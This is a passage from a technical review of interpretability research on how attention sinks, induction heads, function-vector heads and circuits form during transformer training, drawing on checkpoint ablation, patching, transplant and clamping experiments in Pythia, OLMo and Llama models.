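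$$R_v = \log \mathbb{E}_{p_v}\!\left[e^{\varepsilon s}\right] - \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{p_v}[s] \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\text{Var}_{p_v}(s) = \frac{\text{Var}_{p_v}(s)}{2\,(e^{\alpha_v}+M)^2}.$$

Raising $\alpha_v$ always lowers this risk, but by less and less. Once $e^{\alpha_v}$ is much larger than $M$, the slope is about $\text{Var}_{p_v}(s)\, e^{-2\alpha_v}$. With $\pi_v$ for the frequency of character $v$, gradient descent then gives

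$$\frac{d\alpha_v}{dt} \approx \pi_v \text{Var}_{p_v}(s)\, e^{-2\alpha_v} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; e^{2\alpha_v} \approx 2\pi_v \text{Var}_{p_v}(s)\, t + \text{const} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \alpha_v \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{const}.$$

Guo and colleagues prove the last step without the approximations, showing that the gap between $\alpha_v$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ stays bounded however long training continues. Every tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15 to the score. The character's frequency and the amount of interference affect only the constant.

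This also explains the mismatch between the risk curve and the attention curve. Substituting the solution back into $R_v$ shows that the excess risk falls in proportion to $1/t$. On a plot it soon looks like zero, but it never reaches zero, and the remaining risk keeps raising the score.

### Why the value vector shrinks

Now hold all the scores fixed at a common value $\alpha$ and let $\beta$ learn. Its entries change according to

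$$\frac{d\beta_k}{dt} = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M} \sum_v \pi_v\,(p_{vk} - q_{vk}),$$

where the sum runs over the non-trigger characters. Both $p_v$ and $q_v$ add up to one, so the changes across all entries cancel, and the average of $\beta$ never moves from its starting value $\bar\beta(0)$. Learning stops when $q_v = p_v$. That requires $e^{\alpha}\beta_k + s_k$ to be the same for every $k$, which gives

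$$\beta_k \to \bar\beta(0) + e^{-\alpha}(\bar{s} - s_k),$$

with $\bar{s}$ the average of the $s_k$. The second term cancels the interference. When $\alpha$ is large there is little interference to cancel, so every entry of $\beta$ ends up close to the same small number. If $\beta$ starts out random, its length falls by a factor of about the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 8 for a vocabulary of 64.

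Guo and colleagues call the interaction between these two effects mutual reinforcement. When a start token has a small, constant value vector, attending to it is harmless, so its score rises. As the score rises, anything in the value vector that distorts predictions does more harm, and the vector has less interference left to correct, so it flattens and shrinks.

### The gap in the theory

Each half of the argument holds one variable fixed while the other learns. For the case where both learn together, Guo and colleagues prove only that a family of solutions is stable and optimal. In this family, all the scores equal some common $\alpha$, and $\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha}s_k$ for any constant $c$, so $\alpha$ need not be large. At $\alpha = 0$ the start token gets no more attention than any other position, but its value vector cancels the interference exactly and the excess risk is zero. Guo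 and colleagues acknowledge this and report that, in practice, trained models settle at a fairly large $\alpha$.

The assumption of fixed counts is probably the cause. A single vector $\beta$ can cancel the interference only if the interference is the same in every context. In real sequences the counts vary, so a $\beta$ that cancels it in one context won't cancel it in the next. A large $\alpha$ suppresses the interference in all of them. Ran-Milo's proof that softmax models need a sink is consistent with this, since it concerns a related task with random non-trigger inputs.

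Guo and colleagues also trained the simplified model with Adam, letting the MLP learn too, and its curves closely resembled those of the full transformer. But they had to add a trainable matrix acting on $\beta$. Without it, the start token's value remained a sizeable bias instead of shrinking towards zero. The theory therefore explains the growing attention better than it explains how small the value vector becomes.

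### Retraining without softmax

If sinks form because softmax weights must sum to one, a model without that constraint shouldn't form them. Guo and colleagues tested this by retraining the one-layer model with ReLU attention, which replaces softmax with $\max(0, \text{score})$. A ReLU head can give every position zero weight and so contribute nothing.

The ReLU model's risk on both subtasks reached the Bayes risk after about 200 steps. The start token's attention scores did not rise, and its value vector did not shrink. Because no model can have a risk below the Bayes risk, the ReLU model did not perform worse for lacking an attention sink, so Bigram-Backcopy does not require one.

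This fits with Ran-Milo's theorem, which applies only to softmax models. In further experiments with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a strong sink in at least one head per layer of the softmax model when no trigger was present. The ReLU version put almost no attention on the start token throughout. The task requires a head that can switch itself off, and a softmax head can do that only by attending to something harmless.

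The ReLU model also learned faster than the softmax model, which took about 1,000 steps. The missing sink isn't necessarily the reason, because changing the attention function also changes the size of the head's outputs and gradients, and either could affect the speed.

### Retraining without Adam

In many large language models, the sink token also has a residual vector far longer than any other token's, because of extreme values called massive activations. The one-layer model and its two-layer versions didn't have them, but Guo and colleagues found them in three-layer models trained on Bigram-Backcopy. The start token's residual norm grew linearly throughout training.

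Training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam removed the very large norms but not the sinks. ReLU attention with Adam didn't produce large norms either, so the large norms required both softmax and Adam.

They propose that a growing sink keeps pushing the start token's residual vector in one direction. Normalisation layers rescale each vector before it passes to the next component, so the longer the vector gets, the less further growth changes the output. They calculate that the gradient shrinks at least as fast as $\log t / (\sqrt{t}\, m^3)$, where $m$ measures the vector's length, so growth nearly stops under SGD. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so its steps stay roughly constant as the gradients shrink, and the vector keeps growing. A simulation of $m$ alone reproduced both behaviours.

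### Evidence from Llama, OLMo and GPT-2

Guo and colleagues chose the Llama 2-7B head that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia because what activates it is easy to interpret. Head 20 in the same layer also switched between active and dormant, but they found no link between its state and whether the text was prose or code. The active-dormant pattern may therefore be common even in heads where nobody can identify the trigger.

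Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, found the same switching in induction heads. On ordinary text, three induction heads in GPT-2 small put between 79% and 97% of their attention on the first token. When Li showed models a random sequence twice, 84% to 93% of the attention during the second copy moved to the tokens that induction predicts. A researcher who looked only at ordinary text might conclude that these heads do nothing.

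To see how sinks develop, Guo and colleagues examined published checkpoints from throughout OLMo-7B's training. They used the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and averaged over the heads in layer 24. Attention to the first token and the first full stop rose quickly to between 90% and 100% of the total and stayed there. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of these two tokens shrank while their attention scores continued to rise. The first token's residual norm grew linearly, as in the three-layer models. They found similar trends in 128 short passages from Wikipedia.

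The theory's most specific prediction is that all the other tokens should end up giving the sink nearly the same score. Guo and colleagues appended 128 random tokens to the prompt, one at a time, and found that the scores for the two sink tokens varied much less than those for other tokens. They found weaker support for the prediction of logarithmic growth, which they list as inconclusive for large models, although the growth was roughly logarithmic between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

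The OLMo measurements are progress measures, so they can't show that shrinking values caused rising attention or the reverse. Testing the cause requires changing something and training again.

### Head size and the number of sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this at a much larger scale in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). They repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. For each run they reported the sink ratio (the share of heads that behave as sinks) and the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). The baseline had a sink ratio of 46.0% and a perplexity of 10.1.

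Head dimension, the length of a head's query and key vectors, affected the sink ratio more than any other head setting. With 32 heads per layer, raising the dimension from 8 to 128 increased the ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. Raising the number of heads from 8 to 32, with the dimension held at 128, increased it only from 37.1% to 46.0%.

Larger heads also give the model more parameters, which could be the real cause. Sun and colleagues therefore trained another series in which the dimension multiplied by the number of heads was always 4,096:

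| Head dimension | Number of heads | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 256 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 128 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 32 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | 16 | 52.1% | 10.1 |

The trend is the same, so the total size of the attention layer can't explain it. The paper's geometric explanation is that, to form a sink, a head must give the first token's key a high score for almost any query while still telling the other keys apart. With only eight dimensions, there may not be room for both.

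Perplexity also changes down the table, so some models may have fewer sinks simply because they have learned less. Other runs in the same study suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The run with 512 small heads had a perplexity of 10.7 and a sink ratio of 11.0%. Halving the learning rate gave the same perplexity but a sink ratio of 31.8%, and switching off the learning-rate decay gave the same perplexity with a ratio of 56.8%. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so differences of a few points may not mean much, but gaps this wide probably do.

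These results amend Guo and colleagues' account more than they contradict it. In the simplified model, $\alpha$ is a free number that can grow without limit. In a real head, $\alpha$ is the product of a query and a key, and small heads may be unable to make it large for every token at once. But doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio to 63.3%, as expected if attention to the sink keeps growing after most of the learning is done.

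Sinks depend on which positions the training loss covers, as well as on softmax. When Sun and colleagues computed the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% with no change in perplexity. They suggest that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when predicting from nearby ones. The simplified model doesn't include distance between tokens, so this result could not have been predicted from it.

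### Sinks without massive activations

Guo and colleagues' SGD experiment suggested that sinks can exist without very large residual norms, and Sun and colleagues confirmed this by retraining at 7 billion parameters. When they added a normalisation step to the output of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the sink ratio fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. When they replaced the normalisation with a bounded function applied to each number separately, the largest activation fell to 153 and the sink ratio rose to 61.0%.

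Interventions on trained models had suggested the opposite. In a model with three MLPs and two attention layers, Guo and colleagues zeroed the first attention and MLP block, which removed the large norm and the attention sink in the middle layer. When Li overwrote the three residual dimensions that carry the massive activations in Llama-3-8B, average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Overwriting random dimensions had no such effect.

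Both sets of results can be right. The finished Llama model relies on its massive activations to produce sinks, but a model trained without them builds sinks in another way. Finished models also differ in whether they rely on massive activations for sinks. Li's intervention left attention to the first token almost unchanged in GPT-2 (0.547 before and 0.550 after) and slightly higher in Pythia-410m, another open model. Loss rose sharply in all three models, so a large rise in loss is not a reliable sign that the sinks have gone. The test used only eight sequences, but the difference between the models is large.

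### Giving heads an off switch

If a sink is how a softmax head switches itself off, a model with an explicit switch should need fewer sinks. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show why the two are nearly equivalent. When the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output before the output matrix is

$$\sum_{s} a_{t,s}\, v_s \approx (1 - a_{t,\text{sink}}) \sum_{s \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{a}_{t,s}\, v_s,$$

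where $\tilde{a}_{t,s}$ are the attention weights rescaled to sum to one without the sink. The factor $1 - a_{t,\text{sink}}$ works like a volume control. Gated attention adds such a control directly, by multiplying the head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1.

Sun and colleagues gave each head in their 7-billion-parameter models its own gate, computed from the current residual vector. This reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% without changing the perplexity. The sink ratio was still 41.3% with a gate that was the same for every input, and 41.1% with one that depended only on the token's position. Heads evidently need to switch off in some contexts but not others, which matches the active-dormant account.

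Other retraining experiments support the role of normalised weights but show that strong sinks are not inevitable with softmax. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) compares several attention functions in two-layer models trained on an induction task. Functions whose weights are positive and sum to one consistently produced more sink heads than the alternatives. However, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in 152-million-parameter models that kept softmax, normalising each head's output after it had combined the values was enough on its own to weaken the sinks considerably.

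Removing the sinks does not make idle heads contribute. Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with ordinary attention, with gated attention, and with a learned sink parameter that absorbs attention but has no value vector. In all three designs, a few heads came to dominate each layer during training while others contributed little. Gated models became unbalanced earliest, perhaps because the gate works from the start and doesn't first have to form out of a real token. The sink is therefore better understood as one way for a head to be idle than as the cause.

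### The smeared-key experiment

Changing the architecture can also make a mechanism easier to learn. Olsson and colleagues did this for induction heads. A standard induction head needs an earlier layer because its keys must contain the preceding token. They removed that requirement by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(g^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(g^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h.$$

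Here $g^h$ is a single trainable number for head $h$, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If a text contains A followed by B, the key at B now contains some information about A. When A appears again, a head can find B without a previous-token head, even in a one-layer model.

They worked out in advance what different hypotheses predicted. If induction heads drive the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with the changed architecture should show the jump, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it sooner than their unmodified counterparts.

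This is better evidence than the original coincidence in timing, because the researchers moved one event and the other moved with it. It also weakens the main alternative explanation, that the improvement comes from learning to chain heads across layers, because a model with only one layer also got better at using context.

The experiment does not show that large models use the same mechanism. Olsson and colleagues rate it as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They call induction heads the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, and note that other mechanisms could contribute in larger models or take over later in training.

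### What else an architecture change alters

Smeared keys let every head in every layer match on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could improve predictions that involve no repetition. In deeper models, heads that would have had to attend to the previous token can learn to do something else. If the in-context learning score rises, some of the increase could come from these side effects rather than from induction.

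One way to test this is to mix each key with the key from two positions back. That adds the same number of parameters and blurs the keys just as much, but a single head could no longer use the mixed keys to find the token that came right after A. If one-layer models still showed the jump, induction would not be the explanation.

A single change to the architecture can have several effects, as gated attention shows. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) argues that a gate on the values lets a head abstain, meaning that it contributes nothing, and also filters out irrelevant content from what the head reads. Wang built a separate mechanism for each effect and trained matched models of 10 million to 350 million parameters. In the smallest models, almost all the benefit of gating came from abstention. At 350 million parameters, filtering contributed as much as abstention, so a researcher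 who tested gating only in small models would have credited the whole gain to abstention.

A mechanism controlled by the query removed the attention sink, but a gate that depended only on each value left it in place. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that fixed gates do little. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone because the studies used different designs and model sizes.

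An architecture change can show that a kind of mechanism is unnecessary, as ReLU attention did for sinks, or sufficient, as smeared keys did for in-context learning in one-layer models. But even a well-controlled change affects all the heads it is applied to, so it can't show which heads in an ordinary trained model produce a behavior.

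## Ablating and patching saved checkpoints

Researchers can follow a head through training by ablating or patching it at successive checkpoints and plotting the effect against the training step. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at powers of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A step covers about 2 million tokens. Several sizes also have repeat runs with different random seeds.

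### Choosing heads before measuring them

Choosing heads with the same measurement that one later reports can easily make their effects look larger than they are. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads matters for a task, and each measured effect is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 144 will still average about 0.26, but measuring that head again on new prompts would give an effect of around zero. A careful researcher therefore chooses heads on one set of prompts, freezes the choice, and measures the effect on prompts that share no names or wording with the first set.

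Freezing the choice of head also ensures that a curve over training follows the same head throughout. If a researcher instead picks the strongest head again at every checkpoint, the curve can stay flat even when a different head takes over the same function.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, followed heads this way through the training of two Pythia models. They studied how a model separates the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They scored the model by how well the distance between its internal vectors for the word in two phrases predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. They picked heads whose attention to the disambiguating word rose along with this score, then zeroed those heads' query and key weights at each checkpoint. As a control, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

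In the 14-million-parameter model, disabling one head in layer 3 hurt performance early in training, and disabling its neighbour hurt performance later. In the 410-million-parameter model, the effects were about 30 times smaller, and by the end of training they looked the same as those of disabling control heads. That model has 384 heads, so others may well perform the same function. Rivière and Trott chose and tested heads on the same sentences, but they chose them by attention rather than by the effect of ablation, which makes selection bias less serious.

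### A task that early models get wrong

In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The task has become a standard test case because earlier work traced how GPT-2 small solves it.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one, and counted an answer as correct if it was above zero. They varied the order of the names so that the models could not find the answer from position alone.

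Early in training, all three models choose the wrong name more often than the right one. The 160M model's accuracy starts near one half, falls to 0.317 at step 2,000, and later climbs to almost 1. Dahiya and Blondin call the lowest point the floor and the last checkpoint the mature model. The floors of the 410M and 1B models are 0.293 and 0.363. Nine other training runs of the 160M model, which differ in random seed, data order or initial weights, also fell below chance.

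This does not show up in the overall loss. On a fixed sample of text from Pythia's training corpus, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Sentences that test this skill are presumably too rare to noticeably affect the average.

The low accuracy also makes the error look more severe than it is. When its accuracy is lowest, the 160M model gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On almost 99% of prompts, its most probable next token is neither name.

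### The second "John"

To locate the harmful information in the prompt, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model, with that from a matched prompt that had a different name there, such as "Alice". This raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200 at the floor and lowered it from 3.790 to −0.333 in the mature model.

A random vector of the same length had almost the same effect both times. The change therefore comes from losing the original information and not from inserting "Alice". Dahiya and Blondin then used random vectors at other positions:

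| Position replaced | Change at the floor | Change in the mature model |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| The token after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Only the effect of disrupting the second "John" changes sign between the checkpoints. With that position disrupted, the model favours neither name by much at either checkpoint. The information there pushes the early model towards "John" by about 1 and the mature model towards "Mary" by about 4. A researcher with only the finished model would correctly conclude that it depends on this information, but would have no reason to suspect that the information had once made its predictions worse.

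The same reversal appeared in larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, and in OLMo-1B, though the early gain in OLMo was only 0.045. The method does not automatically produce a reversal. When Dahiya and Blondin ran a similar test on subject-verb agreement, replacing the vector at a distracting noun changed the score by +0.020 early in training and +0.022 at the end.

### Replacing the copying heads

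Replacing a whole residual vector cannot show which heads use it. Dahiya and Blondin suspected that the heads using it copy the repeated name to the end of the prompt, which raises that name's logit.

They replaced each head's output separately on a selection set of prompts. A head qualified if replacing its output raised the correct name's probability and that name's lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. This left 21 of 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and then kept the list fixed.

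Replacing the frozen heads' outputs with their outputs on another prompt can mislead, because that prompt contains names of its own. Suppose the heads contribute nothing to either name's logit on the original prompt, but add 1 to the logit of "Mary" on the other prompt. The patch would raise the logit difference by 1, so the heads would look harmful on the original prompt even though they contributed nothing to either name there.

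Dahiya and Blondin avoided this with a form of mean ablation that they call control-mean replacement. They averaged each frozen head's output at the last position over prompts in which no name repeats. These prompts use many names, in both orders, so the average isn't tied to any one name. The prompts share no names or sentence templates with those used to measure the effect.

With these averages in place, the logit difference rose at every floor: by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. It rose by 0.180 in another 160M model, which Dahiya and Blondin analysed because it had checkpoints every 50 steps around the floor. All four 95% intervals exclude zero, though the last one only barely does. When Dahiya and Blondin also required the correct name to gain on the unrelated third name, the intervals excluded zero only for the official 160M and 410M models.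 The intervals are based on three or four sentence templates per model, so the results for the 1B model and the other 160M model need more support.

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether any heads that attend to names would have given the same result. They built 200 alternative sets from the same layers, matched on properties such as attention to each name and output size. In the official 160M model, replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.092 on the prompts used for this comparison, while replacing the best alternative set raised it by 0.056. In the other 160M model, the increases were 0.319 and 0.316, respectively. The choice of heads clearly matters in the first model, but only probably in the second.

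A separate test supports calling them copying heads. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that these heads read at the first "John" with those of a different name. In the official 160M model, this lowered the logit of "John" by 2.025 and raised that of the substituted name by 2.257.

Replacing the same frozen set of heads helped much less at later checkpoints, and in the official 160M model these heads eventually supported the correct answer.

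### Transplanting a mature head

To see what changes as the model recovers, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head whose replacement does the most damage in the finished model. In the 160M model, this is head 9 in layer 8. In the finished model, it puts 93% of its attention from the last position on the second "John", and its output lowers that name's logit. At the floor, it puts less than 1% of its attention there, but a thousand steps later it puts 85%.

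So far the evidence concerns only timing. To test causation, they copied the head's mature query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the floor checkpoint, with no other changes and no further training.

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | After the transplant | Mature model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% |
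| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen mature heads at once closed between −5% and 11% of the gap, so being mature is not enough for a head's weights to help. The early head was also not a weak version of the later one, since accuracy rose only from 0.317 to 0.363 when Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output by 16 at the 160M floor.

The rest of the early network could use the transplanted mature head even though it had not been trained with it, so much of the early error comes from the lack of a head that suppresses the repeated name. Other heads matter too. In the 410M model, also transplanting eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed to 88.1%. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output with its mean in the mature 160M model, the logit difference fell from 3.790 to 1.131, but accuracy was still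 0.777.

That last drop may be slightly exaggerated, because they chose the head with the largest drop. The transplant is better evidence because it measures something else.

### Patching attention into the previous checkpoint

A transplant moves everything a head has learned, so it can't separate learning where to attend from learning what to write. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved only the attention weights, and only from one checkpoint to the one before it.

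The experiments used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. Each task was a single prompt, such as a string of numbers followed by the same string with its last number missing. A capability counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the correct next token was the most probable.

The time of emergence varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never succeeded on the repeated string, while all ten runs succeeded at 160M and at 410M. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. Because of this spread, if a model retrained with a head disabled learns later than a single control run, the cause might be the seed.

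The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues ran the later checkpoint on the prompt, saved one head's attention weights, and ran the earlier checkpoint with those weights in place:

$$\tilde{o}_t = W_O^{\text{before}} \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}^{\text{after}}\, v_s^{\text{before}}.$$

The head now attends to the positions it will soon learn to attend to, but still reads and writes with its old value and output matrices. They did this for each head separately, ranked the heads by how much the correct token's probability rose, and then patched the top 16 together. This brought out the capability in a checkpoint that did not yet have it and recovered most of the jump. The earlier network was nearly ready and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

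Patching more heads gave larger gains, and no single head accounted for the jump. Baherwani and colleagues attribute this to heads learning patterns that complement each other. On the repeated string, for example, one head attends to the previous token and another to the token to copy. That can't be the whole reason, because an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head once its attention is patched. The need for up to 16 heads suggests that several heads share the copying, each adding a little to the correct token's logit.

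One of the patched heads fits Dahiya and Blondin's account well. On the "Mary and John" prompt, its attention from the last position went largely to "John" before the capability emerged and mostly to "Mary" afterwards.

Baherwani and colleagues were less strict about selection. They chose the 16 heads on the same prompt they used to show the effect, so the result may not carry over to other prompts. In the 410M model, they also compared the lists of heads for different copying prompts. On average, two lists shared 23% of their combined heads, against about 5% for random lists, but most of the heads still differed from one prompt to the next.

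Before choosing the 16, they also discarded any head whose attention to the first token rose at every position, because many of the top-ranked heads at early checkpoints were turning into attention sinks. This made the remaining patterns easier to interpret. But the discarded heads had ranked highly because patching them helped, so learning when to stay idle may be part of what makes a capability appear.

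### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The capabilities discussed so far involve copying from the prompt. Large models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, after seeing "hot: cold" and "tall: short", a model can answer "early" with "late". Researchers call this few-shot learning, and many use "in-context learning" to mean exactly this. Olsson and colleagues' token-loss difference does not measure few-shot learning.

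Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two kinds of head that researchers had proposed as the source of this ability. Induction heads are one. Function-vector heads are the other, and their output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged a head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, giving $\bar{o}^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the average. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

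$$S_{\text{FV}} = q\left(y \mid \tilde{x};\, o := \bar{o}^{\,t}\right) - q\left(y \mid \tilde{x}\right),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt. A head scores highly if its output alone can tell the rest of the model which task to do.

They studied 12 finished models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score shared no heads. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who ablates the top induction heads may therefore also remove some heads that carry the task.

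Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations in two ways, scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the effect on 19 others. First they removed the top heads of each kind. Both removals hurt few-shot accuracy, and removing function-vector heads hurt it more. Then they removed heads of one kind but spared the top heads of the other. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

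The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues' findings. Induction heads help a model predict repeated text, while in large models other heads contribute most to inferring a task from examples.

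Those results all come from ablating finished models. To study how the heads develop, Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, but did not ablate heads at those checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

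They offer two interpretations. Induction heads may be an early form of function-vector heads, a simple mechanism that training later replaces with a better one. Or the heads that seem to change may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention has spread to other uses. They lean towards the first, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also damages few-shot accuracy. But the first interpretation doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

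### Roles that outlast individual heads

If heads change function during training, an explanation of the finished model might not apply to earlier checkpoints. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had already tested this on Pythia in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task when everything else receives corrupted input.

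Individual heads did change during training, but accuracy on the tasks did not fall. After about 4 billion training tokens, head 6 in layer 4 of the 160M model began to act as a name-mover head, which attends to the correct name and copies it. It suddenly stopped at around 30 billion tokens. Another head, which promotes the next item in a series such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer developed it.

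To find out whether the models' method for identifying the indirect object also changed, Tigges and colleagues selected the heads again at each checkpoint. A head counted as a name-mover, for instance, only if it passed a copying test and ablating it lowered the logit difference. They then used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while holding the other routes fixed, to calculate how much of each stage of the circuit the recognised types of head accounted for. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. They were above 70% for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50% for the earlier stages.

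Tigges and colleagues followed a role, whichever head filled it, while Dahiya and Blondin followed fixed heads, so their results may not conflict, although they appear to. The periods also differ, because Tigges and colleagues examined the circuit only at checkpoints where every type of head was present. That probably excludes the floor, where the suppressing head was almost inactive.

The studies may describe the same head. Dahiya and Blondin list head 6 in layer 4 among the harmful copying heads in the 160M model, and the floor occurs at about 4 billion tokens, when Tigges and colleagues saw that head start copying names. If both studies used the same release of the model, the head learned to copy names before the rest of the network could direct it to the right name.

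The circuit's stability is reassuring for anyone who studies finished models, but the evidence covers only simple tasks in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues expect that circuits may be less stable for harder tasks, which a model could solve in several ways.

### From the order of events to their cause

Dahiya and Blondin's interventions show that a head can do harm at one checkpoint and help at a later one, but they cannot show that one head had to form before another could. All checkpoints in a run come from the same training history, so in Pythia the suppressing head always develops in a network that already copies names.

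Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge this. Suppression may become useful only once copying has made the wrong name a serious candidate, in which case copying leads to suppression. Or the model may learn copying faster than suppression from the training data. Either explanation would produce the same checkpoints.

They also trained some small models from scratch, which gives a partial answer. They replaced 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the sequences in a corpus of Wikipedia text with examples of the naming task, then tested each model on unseen names. With 5% or 15%, accuracy dipped below one half and then recovered, for all three seeds. With 30%, accuracy was already above one half at the first test after training began, and it never dipped. With 0%, the models never learned the task. The dip therefore depends on the mix of data, and not every model visibly goes through it. But they measured accuracy in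 these runs and not what the heads were doing, so the 30% models may still have learned copying first, too quickly for the tests to detect.

Yin and Steinhardt's first interpretation has the same gap. By step 16,000, induction heads have already influenced about 15,000 steps of updates to every other head, so ablating them then would be too late to test whether function-vector heads need them to form. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training instead. If function-vector heads still formed at the usual time and worked as well as before, induction heads would not be necessary for forming them.

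## Holding parts of the network fixed while the rest learns

Removing induction heads during training, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest, requires control over them from the first step. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a general method for this called clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the model learns. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch selected neurons on or off.

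A clamp can disable a component or supply one that works perfectly from the start of training. If the rest of the model learns much faster with the supplied component, the lack of that component was probably slowing its learning.

### How clamping works

A training step under a clamp goes as follows:

1. The model starts processing a batch of examples as usual.
2. Wherever a mask $m$ equals 1, the program discards the computed activation $a(\theta)$ and inserts a chosen value:

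$$\tilde{a} = m \odot a^{\text{set}} + (1 - m) \odot a(\theta).$$

3. The later layers compute from $\tilde{a}$, and the program calculates the loss.
4. Gradients flow back to every weight that still affects the loss. An inserted constant doesn't depend on any weight, so no gradient passes through it.
5. The optimiser updates the weights, and the next step begins with the clamp still in place.

If the clamp fixes a head's attention weights $a_{t,s}$, the head's query and key matrices no longer affect the loss, so they stop learning. Its value and output matrices keep learning and can adapt to the fixed pattern. The values the clamp inserts can differ between inputs. They can also come from an extra pass through the same model, in which case gradients can flow through that pass too.

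In Adam Scherlis's test of idealised attention patterns, by contrast, the models had already finished training, so their other weights could not adapt.

### A task that requires looking back

Singh and colleagues used small models with two layers of attention, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contains two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image that matches one of the first two. The model has to give the query's label. If the sequence is A 0 B 1 A, the answer is 0.

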